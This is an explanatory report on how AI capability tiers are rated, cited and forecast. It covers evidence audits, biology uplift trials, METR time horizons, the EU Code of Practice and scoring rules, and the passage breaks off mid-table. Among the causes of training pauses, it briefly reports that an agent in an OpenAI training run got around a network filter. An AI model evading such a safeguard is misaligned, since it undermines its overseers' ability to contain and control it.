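Tier 4 of the boiler scale requires a system to cope with rare or altered installations and recognise when the house is unsafe. An engineer's article predicting such a system by 2029 shows only that one engineer expects it. Readers can check any reasons the article gives, but the engineer's reputation can't replace a demonstration.

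If three releases scored 61%, 72% and 83% on the tier 3 test, an extrapolation might predict 94% for the next. That would be a strong pass at tier 3 but poor evidence for tier 4, because the test contains no altered installations or unsafe houses. The data support the trend in tier 3 scores, but applying that trend to tier 4 is an assumption.

Arguments about limits are at the bottom of the ranking because they cannot show that anyone has built or will build a system, but they can sometimes rule one out. Suppose two equally common faults look identical in photographs, produce the same answers to every question a householder could be asked, and together make up 30% of cases. Every system would have to guess between them and would be right half the time, so none could exceed 85% accuracy. If the descriptor required 90%, no system could meet it without more information. The argument fails if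 any of its premises is false, and a householder might be able to tell the two faults apart by taking a temperature reading.

Some citations also point to definitions or scenarios, which are not evidence that a capability is possible. For example, *Levels of AGI* defines a Superhuman level for general systems, so a table that cites the paper for that level has support only for the wording of the definition.

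Until the table's maker can cite a test of a hypothetical capability, the entry should label the capability as hypothetical and describe the source as a forecast or an argument.

### When many citations are one source

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public evidence could not support the planned analysis, so audited the evidence instead. The audit covers 62 selected systems and runs to 12 August 2026. Of these systems, 35 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the other 27 are closed. Costa checked which systems had both an estimate of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train the model) and a task horizon from METR.

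| | Closed | Open-weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in the sample | 27 | 35 | 62 |
| With a compute estimate | 8 | 35 | 43 |
| With a task horizon | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| With both | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Although many systems in this record have either a compute estimate or a task-horizon measurement, only seven have both and can be used to extrapolate from compute to task horizon. The newest and probably most capable systems are missing from those seven, because none of the closed systems from 2026 in the sample has a compute estimate.

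Costa also traced 71 quantitative results, nearly all of them benchmark scores, to their origins. METR's task-horizon programme supplied 52 of them, or 73%, and peer-reviewed publications supplied only six. A common way to measure such concentration is to square each source's share $s_i$ and add up the squares:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2, \qquad \text{effective number of sources} = \frac{1}{H}$$

METR's share contributes $(52/71)^2 \approx 0.536$ to $H$, and the other 15 sources raise the total only to 0.542. The record's 16 sources are therefore as concentrated as 1.85 sources of equal size.

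All 52 results come from the same collection of tasks and the same method of analysis, which helps when comparing systems with one another. But if METR's tasks suit AI better than ordinary work does, all 52 results are too high, and another result from the same programme would not reveal the error. Costa attributes this problem to the lack of other long-running programmes that measure the same systems, not to METR.

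Several citations in one row of a tier table can rest on a single measurement. An entry might cite a METR result, a newspaper article about it, a policy brief that relies on the article, and an expert who gives the result as the reason for her rating. To find out how many measurements support the entry, the table's maker has to trace each citation back to the test that produced the number and count the separate tests. Some tests are only partly independent. If two laboratories run the same questions separately, the second run can expose a mistake in how the first laboratory set up the system, but not a mistake in the questions.

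Costa's audit is a single-author preprint and covers only a selection of systems, chosen partly because they had the records needed for the planned analysis. A broader sample would probably contain an even smaller share of systems with both measurements. METR's share of the results might also be smaller, because the task horizon was one of the things Costa was looking for. Developers hold private data that could fill some of the gaps, but outsiders cannot cite it.

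### Knowledge tests and laboratory work

Two studies from February 2026 measured how much language models help beginners in biology, and someone compiling a table of capability tiers could cite either one to support very different tiers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. The main outcome was completing three tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

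Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that, at the success rate they observed without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would probably have missed an effect of that size, so it does not establish that AI gave no help.

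Other results from the trial suggest some benefit. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did not plan this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

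The second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), compared beginners with and without language models on eight sets of biology problems done at a computer, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Four of the sets also had results from experts who had only the internet, and the beginners with models outperformed these experts on three.

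Both studies can be right, because laboratory work requires skills that a written answer does not. People learn to keep cells free of contamination and to see whether they are healthy largely by watching and practising. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. Beginners also have trouble recognising a wrong answer. For the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group ordered its first materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to order the right ones.

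Beginners may also fail to get the best out of a model, including on knowledge tests. Zhang found that models alone often did better than beginners using them. A model's benchmark score, a beginner's score with the model and a beginner's success in the laboratory are therefore separate measurements, and a descriptor has to specify which one it refers to.

Suppose tier 3 of a biology scale requires AI to at least double beginners' success. Zhang's result supports tier 3 if the descriptor refers to written problems, since the whole interval is above 2. If the descriptor refers to completing laboratory work, the trial by Hong and colleagues is the better source, but it can neither confirm nor exclude tier 3 because its interval includes both 1 and 2. Citing Zhang for the laboratory descriptor would fail at the second link, regardless of the study's quality.

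The age of the trial's models is a problem for the third link. Most of them, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, were available in June 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last weeks. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published by early October 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since both models and users are improving. However, participants had more help than someone working alone with a public chatbot would have had, because the models ran without the filters that block dangerous requests and the laboratory supplied all the equipment and materials.

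### Levels set by the task

Experts can also rate tasks instead of AI systems, and a test then determines which tasks a system can do. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each describing one kind of demand at levels from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. One of their examples is a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. The puzzle may be at level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

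On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle and high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Zhou and colleagues noticed that about one person in $10^{l-1}$ could answer a question at level $l$, and adopted this as a rule of thumb for every scale. By this rule, about one person in 100 can do a level 3 task, and one in 10,000 a level 5 task. The rule is meant to make a 4 on one scale comparable with a 4 on another, but it comes from education statistics rather than from testing people on the questions.

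The researchers rate a system on one scale by selecting questions that place no higher demand on any other scale, then finding the demand level at which the system succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 on natural science and an average score of 62% on the selected questions. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower the average below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. A tier based on ability is therefore less sensitive to the mix of easy and hard questions in the test than one based on average score.

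GPT-4o rated all 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks because there were too many for people to rate. To check its ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 questions and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 means identical ratings. But by the usual formula for this index, two raters using a six-level scale who differed by one level on every question would still score about 0.83. *Scales++* (2025), a method for choosing smaller test sets, also uses GPT-4o to apply the rubrics, so it is not an independent check on GPT-4o's ratings.

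A better check is whether the levels predict which questions a model will answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to make this prediction from a question's demand levels. They compared it with two programs that worked from the question's text, one using a fine-tuned language model and the other using numerical representations of words. The table gives each program's AUROC, the probability that it assigns a higher chance of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one the model got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The figures are averages over 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

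| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Fine-tuned model | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The advantage of demand levels appears on unfamiliar material, where a tier has to be useful. But the predictions also get worse there, especially for strong models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, the figure fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, which are needed to find where a strong model begins to fail.

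The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), it resolves the debate about whether AI can reason, because the two sides had used tests with very different demands. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the method for general readers, adds that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another. A table that cited only one of these tests could put the model in a high or low tier, depending on which test it cited.

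Microsoft also reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure needs checking against the 2025 paper, which gives AUROC values for these two models of 0.882 and 0.870 on familiar tasks, and 0.826 and 0.818 on new benchmarks. The 88% may therefore be an AUROC on familiar tasks rather than the share of predictions that were right, so an entry that cited it as accuracy on new tasks might be wrong about both the measure and the kind of task.

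Demand levels reduce the role of expert opinion without removing it. Experts still write the rubrics and choose the examples for each level, but they no longer have to guess what a system can do. They can also rate the demands of a task that no system has yet completed, which places a hypothetical capability on the scale. When a system will reach that level still has to be forecast.

The first version of the rubrics covers only text, so it could not rate the boiler photographs or the handling of cells. Its ability scores also don't match many tier descriptors. An ability of 4 means success on half the level 4 tasks, so a descriptor that requires 80% success needs a different point on the same curve.

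### What an entry should record

The boiler row already had fields for the source, the system version and the date, but checking the four links requires a few more. The example entry below cites the laboratory trial for the descriptor "access to AI at least doubles the share of beginners who complete the laboratory work".

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim supported | Three linked tasks completed by 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without; ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62. A doubling is neither shown nor excluded |
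| Source type | Controlled trial at one site, registered in advance |
| System version | Leading models from three developers, June to August 2025, safety filters off |
| Date of the test | 26 June to 22 August 2025; published February 2026 |
| Independence | No other source in this row uses these data. An AI industry body was one of the funders and advised on the design, without authority over it |
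| Contrary evidence | Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 63% without. Large gains on computer-based problems in Zhang's study |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026, or earlier if a new trial appears |

The claim should be narrow enough for someone to find it in the source. For example, Hong and colleagues' findings do not support the broad claim that AI does not help beginners in the laboratory. Costa's recommendations for forecasts are a good guide to specifying the system version. They cover the exact model, its tools and supporting software, who or what graded the answers, and how much computing the system could use while answering.

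Raters have to fill in the contrary-evidence field even when they find none, in which case they should list where they looked. An empty field could mean that no contrary evidence exists or that nobody searched for it.

An entry's expiry date should be set from the date of the test, not the date of publication. Hong and colleagues' paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last laboratory session. With a six-month limit, an entry citing it would have expired four days after the paper came out. A limit that short is unrealistic for trials, but it may suit a benchmark that anyone can rerun in an afternoon. An entry should also expire early after events such as a revision of the test, the discovery of faulty questions or the release of a successor to the system.

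If a test shows that some AI system can do a task, the rating remains valid as a minimum for the state of the art after later releases, but a failure can go out of date with the next release. "AI cannot yet do this" therefore needs a much shorter expiry limit than "AI can do this", unless the entry concerns one named product, which can get worse after an update.

An expired entry should stay in the table, labelled as due for review, because deleting it would also delete the evidence. In the OECD's table, whose evidence ends in November 2024, such labels would show readers which ratings to treat with caution. The OECD has proposed keeping a repository of AI test results. If each rating were linked to its tests there, a new best score could prompt a review before the expiry date.

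## Forecasting when a higher tier will be reached

Raters have to forecast when a system will first reach a tier, whereas they can renew an expired entry by running the test again. A forecast is only useful if later events can show whether it was right.

### From descriptor to question

Tier 4 of the boiler scale requires a system to cope with odd installations and spot unsafe houses. One forecaster might give this tier a 20% chance of being reached by 2028 and another 70%, only because they have different tests in mind. The table restates the descriptor as a question with one meaning. All the details are invented.

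| Part | Wording | Why the question needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 200 unpublished cases from the Heating Trades Institute, all rare or altered boilers, 40 of them in unsafe houses | "Cope with" doesn't name a test |
| Score | The right fault in at least 160 cases, a warning in at least 38 of the 40 unsafe houses, and at most 8 false warnings | A system that always gave a warning would catch every unsafe house |
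| Date | The institute finishes the test by 31 December 2028 | Publication could come months later |
| Tools and cost | Six photographs, ten messages, web search, at most EUR 5 per case | A system might pass at a price no householder would pay |
| Systems | Any that the public can use on the day of the test | A developer may have a better one it hasn't released |
| Resolution criterion | The institute's report decides. If it tests no system by the date, the question is void | Somebody has to settle disputes, and the test may never take place |

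The last row can change the forecast a great deal. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a good enough system will exist, and a 70% chance that the institute will run its test, whatever systems exist by then. Her answer is 60% if a missing test makes the question void, but $0.6 \times 0.7$, or 42%, if a missing test counts as "no", because she must then also forecast whether the institute will run the test.

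### Probabilities for several tiers

Forecasters usually find it easiest to give the chance of reaching at least a certain tier by a certain date. Subtracting each figure from the one for the tier below gives the chance that a particular tier will be the highest reached:

$$P(\text{highest} = t) = P(\text{at least } t) - P(\text{at least } t+1)$$

| Tier | Chance of reaching at least this tier | Calculation | Chance that it is the highest |
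|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 − 95 | 5% |
| 1 | 95% | 95 − 70 | 25% |
| 2 | 70% | 70 − 30 | 40% |
| 3 | 30% | 30 − 5 | 25% |
| 4 | 5% | 5 − 0 | 5% |

Tier 2 is the most likely highest tier by 2028, but there is a 60% chance that the highest will be a different tier. A table with only "tier 2 by 2028" would leave out that uncertainty.

Reaching a higher tier cannot be more likely than reaching a lower one, because any system that reaches tier 4 has also met the requirements of tier 3. If the forecaster had put tier 4 at 35%, the chance that tier 3 is the highest tier reached would be 30% − 35%, or −5%, which is impossible. This check assumes that the tiers are properly ordered. On a scale like the OECD's for Problem solving, where language models had a level 3 feature without fully meeting level 2, a forecaster could reasonably give a higher level a greater probability than a lower one.

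The chance that a tier will have been reached by a given date also cannot fall as the date gets later, since anything that happens by 2028 has also happened by 2030. This doesn't apply to forecasts of the tier of the best system on sale on a given day, because that tier could fall if a developer withdrew a product.

Averaging keeps the figures consistent if every expert answers every question, but can make them inconsistent if some skip the hard ones. Suppose a cautious expert gives tier 3 a 10% chance and leaves tier 4 blank, and a bolder one gives 60% and 50%. The averages are 35% for tier 3 and 50% for tier 4, although neither expert made a mistake. The organiser should check each expert's answers before combining them. If an expert's answers fail a check, the organiser should show them the negative probability those answers imply, so that they can decide which one to change.

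Passing the checks is no sign of accuracy. A forecaster who answered 50% to everything would pass them all.

### A published forecast with three tiers

*AI Capabilities Forecasts*, a single-author blog post from around the end of 2025, is a good forecast to practise on because it gives a probability for every tier at 2, 5 and 10 years. The tiers are loosely based on *Levels of AGI*. Tier 0 is AI as it was when the post was written. At tier 1, AI is better than at least half of people at more than 20% of economically meaningful tasks but needs constant human involvement. At tier 2, it is better than 90% of people at 90% of tasks, and at tier 3, it is better than everyone at everything. The last three columns are calculated by subtraction.

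| Tier | Reached by end of 2027 | By 2030 | By 2035 | Highest in 2027 | In 2030 | In 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 75% | 15% | 20% | 35% |
| 2 | 15% | 30% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 20% | 25% | 5% | 20% | 25% |

The forecast passes both checks, since the figures never rise from one tier to the next or fall from one date to the next. It is less consistent with the author's own remarks.

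The post says tier 3 is highly likely, meaning more than 50%, to follow shortly after tier 2. Its forecasts for the end of 2030 are consistent with this, with a 30% chance that AI has reached tier 2 and a 20% chance that it has reached tier 3. By 2035 those chances rise to 40% and 25%. Tier 3 therefore follows by 2035 in only 5 of the 20 percentage points where AI is still at tier 2 at the end of 2030 or reaches it in the next five years. The reason given in the post is that society may see the danger and stop development at tier 2. That possibility evidently lowers the later forecasts for tier 3 considerably.

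The post also gives a 40% chance of reaching tier 2 within ten years "purely through predictable engineering improvement". But 40% is its total for tier 2, which leaves no probability of reaching it through a research breakthrough, even though the post lists about six breakthroughs in the previous 16 years and says another may be needed. The post describes its estimates as agreeing well with prediction markets that put AGI in 2031. If 2031 is the markets' median and their AGI resembles tier 2, they give about a 50% chance by then. The post's estimates are clearly lower, at 30% by the end of 2030 and 40% by 2035.

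These problems don't make the forecast a bad one, and most published forecasts give too few numbers for anyone to find such problems. Its main weakness is that nobody will be able to score it, because the post doesn't say which tasks count towards the 20% or the 90%. Two people could look at the same AI at the end of 2027 and disagree about whether it has reached tier 1.

### Extending METR's time horizon

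The time horizon gives forecasters a trend to extend. METR has people and AI systems attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and uses the time people take as the measure of difficulty. It then fits a curve to each system's results, in which the chance of success on a task that takes people a time $t$ is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the horizon, since the chance of success is one half when $t = h$, and $\beta$ determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

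Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Suppose a tier requires 160 hours, or four working weeks. That is close to the "multiweek software engineering projects" that Sarma and colleagues suggest as a trigger for governments to rethink plans based on slow progress. If the horizon doubles every $d$ days, the wait is

$$d \times \log_2 \frac{160}{12} \approx 3.7\,d$$

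The doubling time depends on where the trend starts, and METR (2026) calculated it for three periods. The last column is for a stricter tier that requires 80% success on 160-hour tasks. With $\beta = 1$, chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple, the stricter tier requires a horizon four times as long, which adds two doublings.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Wait for 50% success | Date | Wait for 80% success |
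|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 | 17 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | June 2027 | 25 months |
| 2019 | 196 days | 24 months | February 2028 | 37 months |

The choice of trend matters more than the starting point. If the true horizon in February 2026 was 8 hours instead of 12, the wait is 0.6 doublings longer, which adds less than two months at the fastest rate and less than four at the slowest.

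However, equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but elsewhere it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

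METR's figures suggest that growth sped up after this easy stretch. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every 170 days. From then until Opus 4.6 it doubled about every 100 days, even though those doublings should have been harder. Fithian's result is therefore a better reason to distrust the longer trends, which mix easy doublings with hard ones, than to conclude that the fast growth is over.

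### When nobody can measure the crossing

On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with the task suite it used from January 2026. That suite had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version. If a system solves nearly all of them, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to half, so horizons of 40 and 400 hours fit the results almost equally well. METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

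Even the slowest of the three trends passes 16 hours by the end of April 2026. By 20 November the three trends give about 113, 55 and 33 hours, so the suite could not show which trend was right or whether a system had reached 160 hours. A forecast question tied to that suite might never resolve, even if AI had reached the tier long before.

METR published an update on that date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents tests of public models on skills relevant to AI research and development (R&D), and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report by *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still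 growing exponentially. The summary gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, which would put the crossing at 160 hours in about May 2027.

The new suite's longer tasks may make a 160-hour tier testable, but a model's horizon can differ between versions of the suite, as Costa's comparison of two earlier versions showed. The question should therefore specify a version and what happens if METR replaces it. One workable rule is to use the new version only if METR has also measured Opus 4.6 on it, and to require a horizon about 13 times that model's, the same multiple as on the old version.

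### What experts can add to the trend

An expert can start by weighting each trend by how much she trusts it. Suppose she gives 30% to the doubling time of 89 days, 50% to 131 days and 20% to 196 days, and thinks there is an 85% chance that growth will follow one of them all the way to 160 hours. She would then put the chance of reaching 160 hours at about 26% by the end of January 2027, 68% by the end of June 2027 and 85% by the end of February 2028. The remaining 15% is the chance that it is reached later or never.

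#### Will the trend continue?

A METR investigation of Anthropic's internal research is the main evidence for even faster growth. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and saw no significant bottlenecks ahead. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the published version omits the bottleneck analysis, as Anthropic wished, so outside experts cannot check the part that matters most for a forecast. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

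An expert who expects progress to accelerate could assume that each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one is 10% shorter, the wait until the horizon reaches 160 hours falls from 16 months to 14. The same assumption makes the horizon infinite after 1,310 days, about three and a half years. That might describe AI that can do a task of any length, or it may only mean that the formula has been applied beyond the range where it holds. The expert has to say which, though the choice makes little difference to the forecast for 160 hours.

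The best-known reasons to expect a slowdown apply from about 2028. *AI Capabilities Forecasts* cites a projection that growth in OpenAI's computing power will slow around then, and a median estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that developers will run out of human-written training data at about the same time. It also cites work by the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who argue that the effect of scarce computing power depends on whether better algorithms can replace it. Only the slowest trend takes until 2028 to reach 160 hours, so these limits matter much more for a tier at 2,000 hours than for one at 160.

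#### Does the test match the tier?

A tier for AI that does a month of research unaided requires more than the ability to complete long software tasks. Developers can train a system by trial and error on tasks that a computer can mark, such as coding and mathematics. Choosing a research direction is harder to train this way because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations in METR's update, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

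Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the trend misleads anyone interested in real work. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. This evidence is useful because the tasks came from actual research, but it covers four months at one company. Employees also choose which tasks to give an AI, and if they hand over harder ones as it improves, its success rate can stay flat while its ability grows.

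Naam's figures and the Anthropic investigation seem to conflict because they measure different things. Human researchers at Anthropic remained in control, and much of the speed-up came from using AI as an assistant. A good assistant can double a team's pace without being able to work alone for a week. Experts should therefore give more weight to evidence like Naam's when asked about a tier for unaided work, and to evidence like METR's when asked about a tier for research speed.

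#### What could interrupt it?

A trend line fitted to earlier results could not have predicted either of two training pauses at OpenAI. In August 2026 the company announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around a network filter, and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

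A two-week pause has little effect by itself. At a doubling time of 89 days, it leaves a developer's horizon about 10% shorter than it would have been. If the question is about the first system from any developer, a competitor may still reach the tier on time. A long pause across the industry would have a much larger effect. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, but that Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump opposed it.

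Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for such cases, because they also tell officials what difference a decision would make. An expert might give a 70% chance of reaching the tier by June 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one. If she thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance, her overall forecast is

$$0.75 \times 70\% + 0.25 \times 10\% = 55\%$$

Someone who disagrees only about the politics can put in another figure for the slowdown and keep the other two.

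Slowing the release of models is different from slowing their development. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased internal models whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. If the company had held them back for a year, the date when a capability first existed and the date when a public system first had it would have been a year apart, and so would the answers to forecasting questions about each.

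### Tiers and forecasts in the EU Code of Practice

In the European Union, some AI developers have formally agreed to make forecasts of this kind. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the July 2025 Code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter applies to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risks" (risks of large-scale harm). Under it, developers must always assess four of these risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation.

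Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires each signatory to define "systemic risk tiers" for these four risks. Under Measure 4.1, the tiers must be "measurable", "defined in terms of model capabilities", and include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model". A signatory may add other factors, such as a model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk, so the tiers are not always based on capabilities alone.

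Measure 1.1 requires signatories to estimate when they "reasonably foresee" that a new model of theirs will go beyond "the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by their current ones. The estimates may be time ranges or probability distributions, and signatories must justify them, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties". Under Measure 3.5, signatories also use "best efforts" to gather information for the estimates by monitoring their models after release.

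The forecast is meant to ensure that safety measures are ready in time. A signatory must describe in advance what it would do at each tier, and Measure 4.2 requires it to act if it can foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable. But it needs to review its whole framework only once a year unless it has reason to do so earlier. At a doubling time of 89 days, the time horizon grows 17-fold in a year, so an annual estimate could be badly out of date before its first review.

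METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a template for estimates, with blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the time until the next tier, and for the justification, assumptions and uncertainties. If the next tier were a 160-hour horizon, the expert with the weights above would enter 11 months for the 10th percentile and 16 for the 50th, counted from February 2026. She would have nothing to enter for the 90th, because her probabilities stop at 85%. The template needs to allow "later than 24 months, or never" so that forecasters don't have to invent a date.

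The same document includes an example tier for AI R&D that would be hard to use as a forecast question. A model reaches the tier if it completes, half the time, realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least 8 hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of machine-learning researchers' work. Opus 4.6 had a long enough time horizon to meet the first condition, if METR's tasks count as realistic projects. For the second, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while METR found that progress on the capability index was 1.9 times as fast. These figures fall on opposite sides of the twofold threshold, and METR doesn't specify which kind of measurement to use. METR offers its tiers only as examples and acknowledges that it doesn't always explain how to measure them.

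Signatories choose their own tiers, so their estimates are hard to compare. If one company sets its next tier at 16 hours and another at 160, and both assume a doubling time of 89 days, the second company's date will be about ten months later even if they agree about everything else. A company that spaced its tiers widely could truthfully report that the next one was far away. Outsiders may never see the estimates, because signatories only have to give the full framework to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees such models.

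The Code allows companies to work together on their estimates, which may take into account "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, would be a natural place to organise this. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, considered how information about the real-world use and behaviour of models could support monitoring after release and the assessment of systemic risks. Such information could feed into the timeline estimates, but the Taskforce does not appear to have published an aggregate forecast by late November 2026. Before it could produce one, the companies would have to agree on a common definition of at least one tier.

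## How accurate expert forecasts of AI capabilities have been

People have made predictions about AI benchmarks for specific dates since at least 2021, and many of those dates have passed, so those predictions can be checked. The OECD panel's forecast for 2026 is still unconfirmed, and the time-horizon forecasts in the previous section are too recent to check. Predictions stated as probabilities have to be scored before they can be compared.

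### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability $p$, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

$$(p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and one who is certain and wrong scores 1. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so has an expected score of $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$, while saying 100% would raise it to 0.30.

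Tournament organisers use Brier scores to find "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts them at 1.5% of participants who had already volunteered out of interest. Most earned their records on geopolitical questions, so studies of AI often compare them with specialists.

A forecast over several tiers needs a different score. Adding up the Brier scores for each tier ignores distance: if AI reaches tier 3, a forecaster who was certain of tier 2 and one who was certain of tier 0 both score 2. The ranked probability score instead treats each boundary as a yes-or-no question and adds up the squared errors:

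$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{t=1}^{4} \left(P(\text{at least } t) - o_t\right)^2$$

Here $o_t$ is 1 if AI reaches tier $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The table applies this to the case where the highest tier reached is 3, using the previous section's forecast, which gave probabilities of 5%, 25%, 40%, 25% and 5% to tiers 0 to 4.

| Boundary | Forecast | Reached? | Squared error | If certain of tier 2 | If certain of tier 0 |
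|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 or higher | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0 | 1 |
| Tier 2 or higher | 70% | Yes | 0.09 | 0 | 1 |
| Tier 3 or higher | 30% | Yes | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| Tier 4 | 5% | No | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.585 | 1 | 3 |

Some researchers divide the total by the number of boundaries, here four, so that the worst possible score is 1.

A forecaster who knew nothing and gave each tier 20% would have scored 0.60, almost the same as the detailed forecast. If AI had stopped at tier 2, the detailed forecast would have scored 0.185 and the equal-odds forecast 0.40. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Judging skill takes many questions, preferably ones whose answers don't all depend on the same events.

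### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of those questions had known answers.

Several questions were about AI, including four about how well it would do on particular tests. Three of these were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

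| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
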